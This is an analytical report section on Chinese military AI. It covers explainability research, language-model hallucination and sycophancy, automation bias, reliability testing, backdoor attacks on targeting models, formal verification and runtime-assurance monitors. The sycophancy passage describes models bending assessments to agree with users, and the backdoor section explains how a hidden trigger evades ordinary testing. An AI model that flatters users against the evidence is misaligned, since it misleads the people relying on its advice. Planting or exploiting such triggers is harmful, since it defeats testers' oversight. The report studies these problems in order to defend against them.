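A pilot working with one drone, or a commander considering one plan, has more time to examine the reasons for a decision than the operator of a large swarm. Bresnick's review contains more examples of concern about explainability than of any other doubt about military AI. Chinese researchers have tried several ways to provide it, including building a system from parts that people can recognize and leaving the system unchanged but working out afterward what influenced its decision. Language models seem to offer an easier way, because an officer can ask them for reasons.

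In each case, a person has to decide whether to follow the machine's advice. An explanation is useful for this if it helps the person tell good advice from bad, which is harder to achieve than an explanation that merely makes sense.

### A dogfight controller with named maneuvers

*Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (Han, Cheng and Lv, 2024) describes software that flies a simulated F-16 in close combat. Han and Cheng work at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China in Chengdu, and Lv works at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an. The paper lists no funder, so it counts as defense-linked.

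The software has three layers. The bottom layer uses conventional control loops to move the throttle, elevator, ailerons and rudder. The middle layer is a library of eight maneuvers, such as a climb, straight flight and a somersault. The top layer is a neural network trained by trial and error. Every second, it receives 12 numbers, including the aircraft's height and speed and the distance to the opponent, estimates how well each maneuver would turn out, and picks the one with the highest estimate.

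In some earlier systems, the network moves the controls directly, so a viewer sees only small adjustments and has to guess which maneuver they produce. Here the viewer can read a label for each maneuver, such as "climb" and then "straight flight". A pilot flying alongside could use the labels to anticipate where the drone will go, and an engineer could use them to notice a climb at the wrong moment.

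But the label describes what the aircraft is doing, not why the network chose it. The network makes that choice using about 140,000 adjustable numbers, none of which corresponds to a reason. The simulated opponent's choices can be explained more fully because it follows a decision tree, a set of written rules. One rule makes it climb whenever it drops below 1,000 meters, and when it climbs, anyone can look up the rule responsible. The network, though harder to explain, won 85.75 percent of 400 simulated fights against this opponent.

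To show that the system is interpretable, Han and colleagues set up two duels, plotted the flight paths, and described afterward why the network's choices had worked. No pilots took part, and nobody had to predict the next maneuver, spot a bad decision or judge when to intervene. The descriptions may well be right, but someone who already knows who won can usually find a plausible explanation for the winner's moves.

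Han and colleagues' robustness tests provide better evidence. The team thinks the network learned to exploit one of the opponent's protective rules. If so, it should do worse against an opponent without that rule, and its win rate did fall, from 85.75 to 55.75 percent. This supports the team's general explanation but can't confirm why the network made any particular choice.

The explanation also applies to only one network. The team trained ten, whose success rates in testing ranged from about 80 to 90 percent, and analyzed the best. Another network might have learned different behavior, so someone would have to redo the analysis after every retraining.

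One of the duels lasted 145 seconds, with a new choice every second. A pilot flying another aircraft couldn't assess every choice in time, so this kind of explanation is better suited to a debriefing. The maneuver library could help more directly with control. Because the network can choose only from the library, designers could block a maneuver that loses height whenever the aircraft is near the ground, without knowing why the network favored it.

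### Which readings mattered

Researchers can get closer to the reasons for a decision by measuring how much each input influenced it. *面向智能空战的有人/无人机协同可解释方法* (Xiong 熊, Zhang 张 and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to help a pilot understand the decisions of a drone that fights alongside a crewed aircraft. Four of the five authors are at Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons, and the civilian National Natural Science Foundation funded the work. The method first uses a Bayesian network, a model of how some events make others more or less likely, to find the key decisions in a stretch of flight. It then calculates Shapley values, which divide the credit for a decision among the inputs.

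A small example shows how the division works. Suppose a drone's score for turning back depends on a fuel reading and a radar warning:

| Information available | Score for turning back |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Fuel reading only | 30 |
| Radar warning only | 20 |
| Both | 70 |

Adding the fuel reading first raises the score by 20, and adding it after the radar warning raises it by 50. The average, 35, is the fuel reading's Shapley value. The radar warning adds 10 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its value is 25. The two values add up to the whole rise of 60 points. A pilot who saw them would know to check the fuel first.

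Shapley values describe the software's calculation, so they can't show whether its inputs are correct. If the fuel gauge is stuck near empty, the drone turns back with a full tank, and the explanation correctly gives the fuel reading as the main reason. This helps a pilot who can check the fuel another way, but it may falsely reassure other pilots that turning back was the right decision.

The method also requires the analyst to choose what value to use when there is no reading. The analyst might assume a full tank or an average fuel level, and the two choices can produce different explanations of the same decision.

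Finally, Xiong and colleagues rebuilt the network's set of inputs. They report that this made the network much easier to interpret without reducing its performance.

### Predicting who wins a wargame

A commander usually has more time than a pilot but must answer less clear-cut questions, such as which side is winning. In *An Interpretable Wargame Situation Prediction Method Based on Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Shang and colleagues (2025) present WarGraph, a model that predicts the winner of a simulated ground battle and marks the moments that mattered most. The researchers work at Chongqing University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and a laboratory fund at the academy's Institute of Automation paid for the research. Although the subject is military, the listed authors and funder are civilian, so the work is not defense-funded or defense-linked.

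The data come from 108 matches between human players in 2021 on a Chinese wargame platform, where up to 14 units move across a map of hexagons. At each of 1,800 time steps, the software records four kinds of relationship: which hexagons have a clear view of one another, which units have spotted which, which are firing at which, and which hexagon each unit occupies. Graph neural networks, which pass information along these links, help compress them into a short summary of each step. A Transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, processes the summaries in order and predicts the winner.

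WarGraph's best accuracy was 90.91 percent. The team used 80 percent of the matches for training and kept only about 22 for testing, so this figure means 20 correct predictions out of 22. The best rival methods got 18 right, so WarGraph's lead of nine percentage points is a difference of two matches. The 95 percent confidence interval for WarGraph's accuracy runs from about 72 to 97 percent because the test was so small.

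The figure is probably also a little too high. WarGraph got 18, 19 or 20 matches right depending on the training settings, and the paper reports the best result without describing a separate set of matches for choosing the settings.

WarGraph predicts the winner of a match only after processing almost the entire record of it. This could help an instructor review a finished game, but a commander in the middle of a battle needs to know how accurate the model is after, say, the first 600 steps.

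The explanation consists of attention weights, which measure how heavily the Transformer draws on each time step. Chen and colleagues display them as heat maps and list the ten highest-ranked steps for each of four matches. In one match, the first of the ten is step 468 and the other nine fall between steps 1,266 and 1,587. The team interprets this as a long standoff followed by heavy fighting. An instructor could go straight to those steps in the replay, but would still have to work out which unit or order had been decisive.

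Attention weights can also be arbitrary. If the battlefield looks identical at two neighboring steps, a model that weights them 0.3 and 0.1 makes the same prediction as one that weights them 0.1 and 0.3, because the total is the same. But the two models' heat maps highlight different moments. This is a realistic concern for WarGraph, because little changes from one step to the next. Steps 1,299 and 1,300 are both in the top ten for the match above, so its ten key moments probably cover fewer than ten events.

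Chen and colleagues treat the heat maps themselves as confirmation that the model is interpretable, without running either of two simple tests. The first is to delete the ten highlighted moments and see whether the prediction changes more than it does when ten other moments are deleted at random. The second is to ask experienced officers to mark the turning points without seeing the heat map, and compare their answers with it.

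### Language models that invent facts

The same issue of the journal includes a paper on language models that make decisions in wargames, *基于大语言模型的兵棋推演智能决策技术*, by Wang (王), Zhao (赵) and colleagues (2025), mostly from the institute that funded WarGraph. A language model can output reasons for its plan in ordinary sentences, which are much easier for a commander to follow than a heat map, but those reasons may be false.

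*Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reviews about 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. Some of the writers point out that ChatGPT only predicts the next word from patterns in its training data. They say it can't recognize errors and can give only random answers on military subjects missing from that data. Shi Lin, an AI safety specialist at a Chinese state research institute, explains in the *Global Times* report *环球时报研究院邀请多位专家聚焦讨论* that a model keeps choosing likely words, and if one of them is wrong, the model doesn't correct itself and the following words build on the mistake.

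According to Takagi, *PLA Daily* writers proposed in 2023 that commanders analyzing a mission ask a model about similar wars in history. A commander planning a river crossing might get an account of a battle with a similar river, similar forces and a convincing outcome. The danger is that the model could have invented the battle. An invented battle would probably fit the commander's situation unusually well, because the model would have based it on the request.

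Asking the model for a source may not solve the problem. Yan (颜) and Hu (胡) (2025), reporters for the state news agency Xinhua, asked an AI program how large an industry would become. It answered that an investment institution expected the industry to reach 5 trillion dollars in 2028, and it provided a link. The linked page mentioned the institution and the 5 trillion dollars, but the forecast was someone else's and the year 2028 did not appear on the page. A busy staff officer who checked the page only for the name and the number would have approved the answer.

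*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study from the American security company Recorded Future, cites a February 2024 article from the PLA's Academy of Military Science warning that the limits of ChatGPT-like models in command systems could have catastrophic consequences. In June 2024, academy researchers and civilian colleagues wrote that current models had serious hallucination problems and were unsuitable for direct use in open-source intelligence, which draws on public information.

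The June 2024 team responded by adapting a model from the American company Meta for military intelligence. An August 2024 article in *PLA Daily*, which Haver also summarizes, emphasizes feeding models current intelligence, because on their own they can draw only on their training data. Both remedies give a model better material but don't change how it generates text, so it can still produce fabricated information.

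Measurements from PLA laboratories are hard to find in the open literature, so the available numbers come from civilian work. Yan and Hu cite a February 2025 report from a Tsinghua University team, in which several popular models had hallucination rates above 19 percent on factual tests. If each statement in a briefing had a 19 percent chance of being false, independently of the others, a five-statement briefing would be entirely correct about 35 percent of the time. However, test questions aren't typical of staff work, and those models are now old.

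Jiang (蒋), Lu (鲁) and colleagues, in *警惕 AI“信口开河”*, tested 37 Chinese and American models at the University of Hong Kong. The models were better at staying faithful to the text and instructions they received than at getting facts about the world right. This supports the advice to supply current intelligence, since a model that summarizes a scout's report should be safer than one that answers from memory. *Large language model hallucination reduction strategy based on the rumor propagation mechanism* (2025), a study from Beihang, treats false output somewhat like a rumor whose spread researchers can study and interrupt.

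### Models that agree too readily

Sycophancy is a different fault, in which a model may answer a neutral question correctly but give a wrong answer to a user who seems to want it. According to the June 2026 *PLA Daily* article that Liu reports, the causes are training methods and feedback from users. During training, people typically compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. If they choose the more agreeable answer in 55 of 100 pairs, the training makes agreeable answers more likely, even though no one asked for flattery.

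The article warns that such a model can endorse obvious errors, distort its assessments to support a choice the user has already made, and omit alternatives. It predicts that this will cause tactical and strategic miscalculations, losses and collateral damage, and describes the danger as far greater in war than in daily life. It calls for action to protect PLA operations.

Suppose two officers give a model the same intelligence and ask for an assessment, but one says the enemy will probably land in the north and the other says the south. If each assessment favors the landing site that officer named, the model is following the user instead of the evidence. A laboratory could run this simple test on a few hundred scenarios and report how often the answer changed. Headquarters could reduce the risk by leaving the commander's opinion out of the question, or by always asking for the case against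 the preferred plan.

In November 2023, according to Haver, researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science suggested that generative AI could check intelligence analysts' conclusions for bias. A sycophantic model would be more likely to confirm the bias.

It also complicates the use of specialized training as a remedy. Haver warns that models trained on ideologically slanted analysis could make PLA intelligence less objective. A model trained on a headquarters' old reports might get more place names right but also repeat the headquarters' preferred assumptions. Its users would then have less reason to question it, because they would find it more accurate and its output would fit what they already believed.

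### How much a reviewing commander catches

The rule that a human commander decides, which Lim traced through *PLA Daily*, works only if commanders notice bad advice. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated recommendation over one's own judgment or other evidence. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) describes it as deference replacing judgment. The paper discusses military command in general, but the problem is not specific to one army.

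Suppose a planning program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right. A commander who accepts them all makes 100 mistakes. Another commander reviews each recommendation, catching half of the bad ones but wrongly rejecting 5 percent of the good ones. That commander makes 95 mistakes by accepting 50 bad recommendations and rejecting 45 good ones. The review raises the share of correct decisions from 90 to 90.5 percent.

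Even this small gain depends on the commander always finding a good alternative to bad advice. If the alternative were wrong half the time, the 50 correct rejections would lead to 25 more mistakes, for a total of 120.

The same reviewer does better with a worse program and worse with a better one:

| Program's accuracy | Mistakes if the commander accepts everything | Bad advice accepted after review | Good advice rejected | Mistakes with review |
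|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| 98% | 20 | 10 | 49 | 59 |

As the program improves, the reviewer catches fewer errors and wrongly rejects more good advice. If the program were right 98 percent of the time, this reviewer would nearly triple the number of mistakes.

Commanders may still have good reason to review the advice, because some mistakes are much worse than others. If the program recommends strikes, accepting a bad recommendation may kill civilians, while rejecting a good one may only let a target escape. If the first mistake counts ten times as much as the second, reviewing the 90 percent program's advice cuts the weighted total of mistakes from 1,000 to 545. If the program instead warns people to take shelter from incoming missiles, ignoring a real warning would be the worse mistake. With the weights reversed, review would raise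 the total from 100 to 500. A rule that commanders must check all advice equally would therefore suit some decisions much better than others.

The assumption that the commander catches half the errors may be too optimistic during a battle. Mackiewicz (2026) writes in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* that stress, uncertainty and organizational pressure make decisions less reliable, especially when time is short. Sycophancy makes the model's errors harder to catch because they match the commander's beliefs. For example, a commander who is already convinced that the enemy will land in the north is unlikely to notice when the model wrongly agrees.

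A second reviewer helps if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently catches half of the 100 errors, only 25 get past both, though together they also reject nearly 10 percent of the good advice. But a second reviewer who checks the plan with the same model may add almost nothing. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call the wider problem "algorithmic monoculture", in which commanders who rely on the same models lose the variety of thinking that would expose the models' errors.

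### When an explanation misleads

An explanation should improve these numbers, but it could make them worse. If the 90 percent program explained its recommendations, a revealing explanation might help the commander catch 80 of the 100 errors. A merely persuasive one would make both good and bad advice more convincing, so the commander would catch only 20 errors but would also reject only 1 percent of the good advice.

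| Explanation | Bad advice accepted | Good advice rejected | All mistakes | Cost if accepting bad advice counts ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 45 | 95 | 545 |
| Revealing | 20 | 45 | 65 | 245 |
| Persuasive | 80 | 9 | 89 | 809 |

The persuasive explanation reduces total mistakes from 95 to 89, so it would look like a success in a study that counted only correct decisions. But the commander now accepts 80 bad recommendations instead of 50, which would be disastrous for strike decisions. A satisfaction survey probably wouldn't reveal the problem either, since people like advice they find convincing. Experimenters need to include bad advice on purpose and count how often people accept it with and without the explanation.

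Language models are especially likely to be persuasive because they can produce fluent reasons for almost any conclusion, but those reasons may have little to do with how the model reached it. According to a *PLA Daily* article that Takagi found, current AI can't understand the motives and causes behind its own conclusions. If that is right, a model's explanation of itself is another piece of likely text, not a report of what happened inside it.

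Researchers can test whether an explanation gives the real reason for a recommendation by changing the facts. Suppose a program recommends moving a fuel depot because enemy artillery can reach it. The tester shortens the artillery's range so that the depot is safe, leaves everything else the same, and runs the program again. If it still recommends the move, but the explanation is now a crowded road, artillery was probably not the real reason. The test isn't conclusive, because there can be several good reasons for a plan. Even so, an explanation is of little use to a commander if it doesn't help anyone predict what the program will do next.

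The Tsinghua group's glossary is right to define explainability and controllability separately, because a faithful explanation does not by itself give anyone control. A pilot who understands exactly why a drone is about to attack still cannot stop it without an abort command. An operator who has that command can stop the drone even without an explanation, though perhaps at the wrong time.

Explanation may also conflict with an advantage that some PLA writers expect from AI. According to Takagi, they expect future AI to fight with new tactics that defy human common sense. If they are right, some of the best plans will come with explanations that experienced officers don't believe. Commanders would have to either reject those plans or judge them by results, for example by playing each one hundreds of times in a simulator. The reliability of those results would depend on how closely the simulated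 enemy resembled the real one.

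## Testing learned behavior before and during use

Commanders who can't judge software by its explanations have to judge it by its record, which requires testing. Testers can check ordinary software against the rules its programmers wrote, but if a drone has learned from examples, nobody wrote a rule for how it should respond to a truck half hidden by smoke. Engineers can run many trials and count the failures, prove mathematically that certain failures can't happen, or add a backup that takes over when the software is about to break a safety limit.

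### Complaints about standards and tests

In the articles from 2020 to 2022 that Bresnick reviewed, Chinese defense authors doubted that they had the standards or methods to test learned behavior. Guo Yongjin and Ju Hongbin, who wrote about unmanned equipment at sea, complained of development in "scattered and chaotic conditions". Others wrote that engineers were building uncrewed boats and submarines without robust standards, and that the PLA lacked common rules for deep learning and data collection. Without shared standards, test results from different manufacturers may not be comparable.

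Niu Yifeng and Wang Chang argued that no one can fully evaluate an autonomous weapon, because it can't be tested in every possible scenario, and that the tests themselves may be dangerous. Xue Ying and Fang Chao found it hard to measure how intelligent a machine is, and thought people would distrust a machine whose intelligence they couldn't verify. Several authors also complained about the cost of trials.

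A few specialists supply much of this criticism. In Bresnick's discussion of standards and testing, seven of the 24 endnotes that cite Chinese articles cite the same one, by Xu Chenhua, on standards for intelligent weapons. But some of the critics seem close to the PLA's own swarm program. Wang and colleagues at RAND cite a 2024 paper on teaching human-machine cooperation by Niu Yifeng and Wang Chang, who are very probably the critics of the same names. One of their co-authors was Xiang Xiaojia, the researcher who described the 200-drone test on state television.

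As a remedy, some of the articles propose that makers of sensors, radios and processors test their products rigorously before anyone links them together. Testers would then examine the combined system, since a drone that behaves well alone may not behave well in a swarm.

### From calls for standards to drafts

By late 2025, Chinese organizations had begun to publish some of the missing standards. Several came from the Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), the learned society that supports the university fund for swarm research. One part of CICC's *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems* (2025) covers verification testing and includes an overall test process. CICC issued it on September 29, along with a part on measuring effectiveness.

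Two more standards, both from CICC, followed on November 20. *Technical requirements for functional safety of complex intelligent systems* (2025) covers functional safety, which usually means preventing harm when part of a system malfunctions. *Technical requirements for testability of complex intelligent systems* (2025) covers testability, which usually means how easily engineers can detect and locate a fault. This standard distinguishes types of test object and levels of testing, much as the earlier critics wanted.

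These are a society's voluntary standards, not national military standards (GJB). A manufacturer can ignore them unless a buyer writes them into a contract. New GJB standards for learned behavior are hard to find in public, but the PLA keeps many of its standards secret. The society's documents therefore may not show what military buyers require.

PLA test units have also been working on the problem. In *Reflections on the Test Evaluation of Military Intelligent Equipment* (2024), Gu, Li and Wang of PLA Unit 91404 in Qinhuangdao propose checking equipment against its specifications, assessing its capabilities and evaluating its condition. They also propose a platform for measuring how intelligent the equipment is. The 2021 plan for a national verification platform had a similar aim, but the platform in the 2024 paper was still only a proposal.

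Gu and colleagues' "incremental assessment" apparently measures what AI adds to equipment. For example, if a minehunting boat finds 70 of 100 practice mines with its old software and 85 with AI, the increment is 15 mines. That figure is useful to a buyer, but it could hide new faults. The AI might find 20 mines that the old software missed and miss five that the old software found. Those five misses would surprise a navy that had learned where the old software was weak. The team's stated purpose is to help generate new kinds of combat power, so they have reason to care about the gain at least as much as the new faults.

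In 2025, *Construction of Intelligent Equipment Capability Evaluation System*, by Peng, Ni and colleagues, still described shortcomings in how testers assess intelligent equipment and set out to correct them. The team came from a civilian university in Anhui, two PLA units and the Naval University of Engineering. The paper appeared in a journal on unmanned undersea systems, one of the areas where the authors Bresnick cites had found standards lacking.

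Swarms need additional standards. *Research on the Comprehensive Test Standard for UAV Swarm* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2025) classifies swarms, works out from likely scenarios what each kind must be able to do, and lists the test standards needed. The paper, from an aviation standards institute called the China Aero-Polytechnology Establishment, recommends real flights as well as "live, virtual and constructive" tests, which combine real vehicles, people in simulators and computer-generated forces. A team with eight real drones could add 92 simulated ones to study a swarm of 100. But the simulated drones wouldn't crowd the real ones' radio channels unless someone programmed that effect.

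*Discussion on the Test of Intelligent Equipment System* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) links the growing importance of such tests to complexity and emergence, in which a group behaves in ways that none of its members does alone. If each of ten drones can be in one of five modes, there are nearly 9.8 million combinations, so testing every mode of one drone leaves most of the swarm's possible states untried. The only address the paper gives is a post office in Jiuquan, the city after which China's oldest space launch center is named. Li, Wu and colleagues may work at a military test base, but the address doesn't prove it.

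Research with a named military funder is easier to find in a neighboring field, the resilience of command networks, which is roughly how well they keep working under attack and recover afterward. *指挥信息系统韧性度量评估研究* (Gu Xiaoyan, Li Jun and Zhang Jinghao, 2024) reviews ways to measure this resilience, though it isn't about learned behavior. All three authors work at a civilian university in Beijing, but a military equipment pre-research fund helped pay for the review.

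### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a drone completes 300 trials without a failure. This doesn't show that it never fails, but it does make a high failure rate unlikely. If the true rate were p, the chance of n clean trials in a row would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails in 1 percent of trials, the chance of it completing 300 trials without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. Testers who see no failures in 300 trials can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free trials gives the approximate upper limit at that confidence level.

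The number of trials grows quickly as the requirement becomes stricter, and even one failure raises it by more than half:

| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

Testers have to decide beforehand how many failures to allow. If they start again after every failure and report only the final clean run, even a poor system will eventually pass. By the same arithmetic, one success, such as the single hit in the Atlas broadcast, rules out only a failure rate above 95 percent.

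A failure rate of 1 percent per drone is high for a swarm. If each of 96 drones has a 1 percent chance of attacking the wrong target on a mission, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error is 62 percent. At one in 10,000 per drone, the chance falls to about 1 percent, but showing that a drone is that reliable takes about 30,000 trials without such an error, or more than four years at 20 trials a day.

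Simulators can run 30,000 trials much faster than physical tests can. Sun and Zheng (2025), in *Digital Testing and Evaluation*, describe a move from physical tests toward digital and eventually "intelligent" ones, and say that theory, training, standards and applications still need work. But clean runs in a simulator are evidence about a simulated drone. If the simulator always draws smoke as an even gray haze, the runs provide little evidence of how well a real drone's camera will work in the smoke from a burning truck.

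Testers can also look for failures deliberately. In *AI-Assisted Security Testing Techniques for Intelligent Systems* (2024), Chen, Li and colleagues at the systems engineering institute of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences review methods for building test benchmarks and generating test cases for deep-learning systems. A test-generating program might change a picture step by step until the software under test mistakes a tank for a bus. This method finds faults much faster than random trials, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how often such pictures occur in use.

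### When tests don't resemble war

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and take place in conditions like those in which people will use the machine. Three hundred flights over the same field on sunny mornings are closer to one test repeated 300 times than to 300 independent trials.

Suppose a drone's software misidentifies a target in 0.1 percent of clear scenes and 20 percent of smoky ones. If only 1 percent of the scenes on a test range are smoky, the overall failure rate is about 0.3 percent, and the drone has a 41 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. In a battle where half the scenes are smoky, the failure rate would be about 10 percent, so the test result, though correct for the range, would be very misleading.

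An army with recent combat experience can estimate how common smoke is in battle, but the PLA has little such experience. Wang and colleagues consider exercises and combat deployment the best sources of the missing data. But the PLA would have to use a system in combat to get the data that would best show whether the system was ready for combat.

Even good combat data would not show how often the drones will fail in the next war, because the enemy chooses some of the conditions. An enemy who discovers that smoke confuses the drones will make more smoke. If every scene is smoky, the failure rate is 20 percent, whatever the average was in earlier wars.

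Testing each condition separately partly solves this problem. The drone in the example would almost certainly fail within its first 300 trials in smoke, and the testers wouldn't need to know how common smoke is in war. But ruling out a 1 percent failure rate in each of 20 conditions would require almost 6,000 trials, and testers would still have to think of the conditions. Combat experience is most useful for revealing problems they didn't think to test for.

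A more basic problem is that operational tests of some Chinese equipment apparently amount only to performance tests in extreme environments. *基于UAF的装备作战试验指标体系构建方法* (2025), a paper on choosing measures for operational tests, attributes this to poor measures. For instance, a team might fly a drone at minus 30 degrees and record its range without testing whether it can find a target. The paper proposes deriving the measures from the mission, the battlefield and the intended effect. A drone meant to find a radar would then have to find one in the cold, with decoys nearby and its radio jammed.

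### Backdoors that ordinary tests miss

An enemy can also tamper with a system so that it still passes its tests. In a backdoor attack, someone alters the training data or the model so that the system behaves normally until it sees a trigger the attacker has chosen. A targeting program might recognize every truck on the test range correctly but classify any truck with a certain yellow mark as an ambulance. If no test picture contains the mark, the backdoor will go undetected even after 30,000 trials.

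Wang and colleagues write that scholars at the PLA Army Research Institute responded to this threat by developing a framework for assessing how vulnerable various PLA AI systems are. They cite *Research on method and architecture for defense assessment of artificial intelligence backdoors* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2024), which is by a different team from the Beihang group that wrote about disturbances.

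Xie and colleagues built a common framework for comparing defenses against backdoors because researchers had been judging their defenses by different measures. It could help a laboratory choose a defense, but it isn't a system for rating the PLA's weapons or planning software. The paper lists affiliations with Shanghai Jiao Tong University's cybersecurity school and a technology center of PLA Unit 32178 in Beijing. The unit may belong to the Army Research Institute, but the listed affiliation doesn't mention the institute. The work is linked to defense through the PLA unit, though a civilian grant from the National Natural Science Foundation paid for it.

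The framework evaluates defenses that look for doctored training data mainly by their accuracy. For defenses that repair or protect a trained model, the main measures include the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs with the trigger that still produce the enemy's chosen answer. Xie and colleagues report that the framework can compare defenses effectively and reveal their strengths and weaknesses.

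Detection accuracy and attack success rate can both be misleading. If an enemy has doctored 100 of 10,000 training pictures, a detector that flags nothing is 99 percent accurate but misses all 100. Testers would also have to count how many doctored pictures the detector finds and how many good ones it rejects. A defense could reduce the attack success rate to zero by making the model answer "unknown" to every picture, so testers also need to check that the model still works on normal pictures.

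Attack success rates also depend on the triggers that testers use. A defense that stops 95 percent of attacks triggered by yellow marks may do much worse against a faint pattern spread across the whole picture. A shared benchmark makes defenses easier to compare, but an enemy may use an attack that the benchmark doesn't include.

### What a proof can cover

In formal verification, engineers describe a system mathematically, state a property, and use software to prove that the property holds for every permitted input, rather than testing a sample of inputs. If the proof fails, the software may produce an example that violates the property.

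Exhaustive checking works well for small sets of written rules. Suppose a drone has five modes, from searching to attacking. Its radio link is either up or down, and an officer's approval is absent, valid or expired. That makes 30 possible states, and a computer can check every transition between them. The rule might be that the drone never attacks without valid approval for its current target. The check could reveal that approval for one truck remains in memory after the drone loses that truck and finds another. Random trials might miss this error for years because it requires a particular sequence of events.

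Learned behavior is harder because a neural network has no short list of rules. Many networks are made of units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Take a tiny network with two such units that turns a sensor reading x into a climb speed y:

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

Engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 meters per second when x is between 0 and 2. A quick method finds the range of each unit's output. The left unit's output is between 0 and 2, and the right unit's is between 0 and 1, so y must lie between −1 and 2. Because 2 is above the limit, the method doesn't prove that the network is safe.

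In fact the climb speed is safe and never exceeds 1 for any reading in the range, including those nobody tested. The quick method did not show this because it combined the largest value of one unit with the smallest value of the other, and these never occur together. The proof has two cases. If x is at most 1, the right unit gives 0, so y equals x and is at most 1. If x is more than 1, then y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

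Verification is difficult because the number of cases can double with each unit that can switch between zero and a positive number. The example here had one such unit, and so two cases. A network with 300 could have as many as 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one. Modern verification programs eliminate many cases at once, but no known method is fast for every network. Verification is much more realistic for a controller with a dozen inputs, such as the one for simulated dogfights, than for a network that processes camera images.

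Engineers have to state a property exactly before they can prove it, which is another problem for networks that use cameras. They can specify that small changes in brightness must not change the network's answer, but they can't write an equation that is true of every picture of an ambulance and false of every other picture. If they could, they wouldn't need to train a network to recognize ambulances. A network might therefore be proven stable and still consistently classify an ambulance as a missile truck.

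A proof also applies only to the model that the engineers wrote down. For example, they may prove that a vehicle always stops in time if its brakes slow it by 5 meters per second squared, but that proof doesn't cover an icy road where the brakes can't slow it that quickly.

### A backup that takes over

Runtime assurance lets engineers use complex software that they may never fully verify. The software controls the vehicle, but engineers add a monitor and a simple backup controller. When the vehicle is about to break a safety limit, the monitor switches control to the backup. Engineers still have to check the monitor, the switch and the backup thoroughly, but this is much easier than verifying a large neural network.

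Most of the design work lies in choosing when to switch. Suppose a ground vehicle travels at v meters per second, its brakes slow it by a meters per second squared, and it takes t seconds for them to respond. The stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 20 meters per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and deceleration of 5 meters per second squared, the vehicle travels 4 meters before the brakes act and another 40 meters while stopping. To avoid a collision, the backup must therefore take over at least 44 meters from an obstacle, even if the brakes work perfectly.

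A real design needs a larger margin. If the monitor checks the distance only every 0.1 seconds, the vehicle may travel another 2 meters before it reacts. If the sensor can also overestimate the distance by 3 meters, the total rises to 49 meters.

Road conditions matter even more. On wet ground that allows braking of only 3 meters per second squared, the vehicle needs about 71 meters to stop. If the backup still takes over at 44 meters, the vehicle would hit the obstacle at almost 13 meters per second, or about 46 kilometers per hour. The monitor must either measure how slippery the ground is or always assume the worst conditions, which would make the vehicle brake unnecessarily on dry roads.

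The monitor also needs a reliable way to detect the obstacle. If it uses the same camera network as the main controller, and the network fails to detect a gray wall in fog, neither the controller nor the backup will brake. A laser rangefinder is a better choice because it tends to fail in different conditions, although thick fog can interfere with it too.

An enemy can exploit a cautious backup. If a convoy of robots stops for every obstacle, a few cardboard boxes could halt it in an ambush. Its commander might then want to switch the backup off, so the designers have to decide whether to allow that. A response that protects bystanders may endanger the mission, which makes the choice of backup partly a military decision. The choice also depends on the vehicle. A fixed-wing drone can't stop in midair, so its backup would need another safe response, such as climbing and circling.

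For weapons, runtime assurance is best at enforcing limits that simple instruments can measure. The backup can use a clock to end an attack after 20 minutes, and a position sensor to stop a drone from attacking outside its assigned area. If jamming makes the position unreliable, the backup can forbid attacks until the position is reliable again. This would give commanders some control even after they lost the radio link. But the backup can't easily stop a drone from attacking the wrong truck within the right area, because no simple instrument can reliably distinguish it from the right one.

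Each time the backup takes over, it can also record the situation for the designers to examine. If the records show that the main controller keeps missing gray walls, engineers can retrain it with more pictures of them. But retraining can also change how the network responds to other scenes. The 300 clean trials and any proof about the old network then no longer apply to the updated software, so testers have to repeat at least some of their work after every update.
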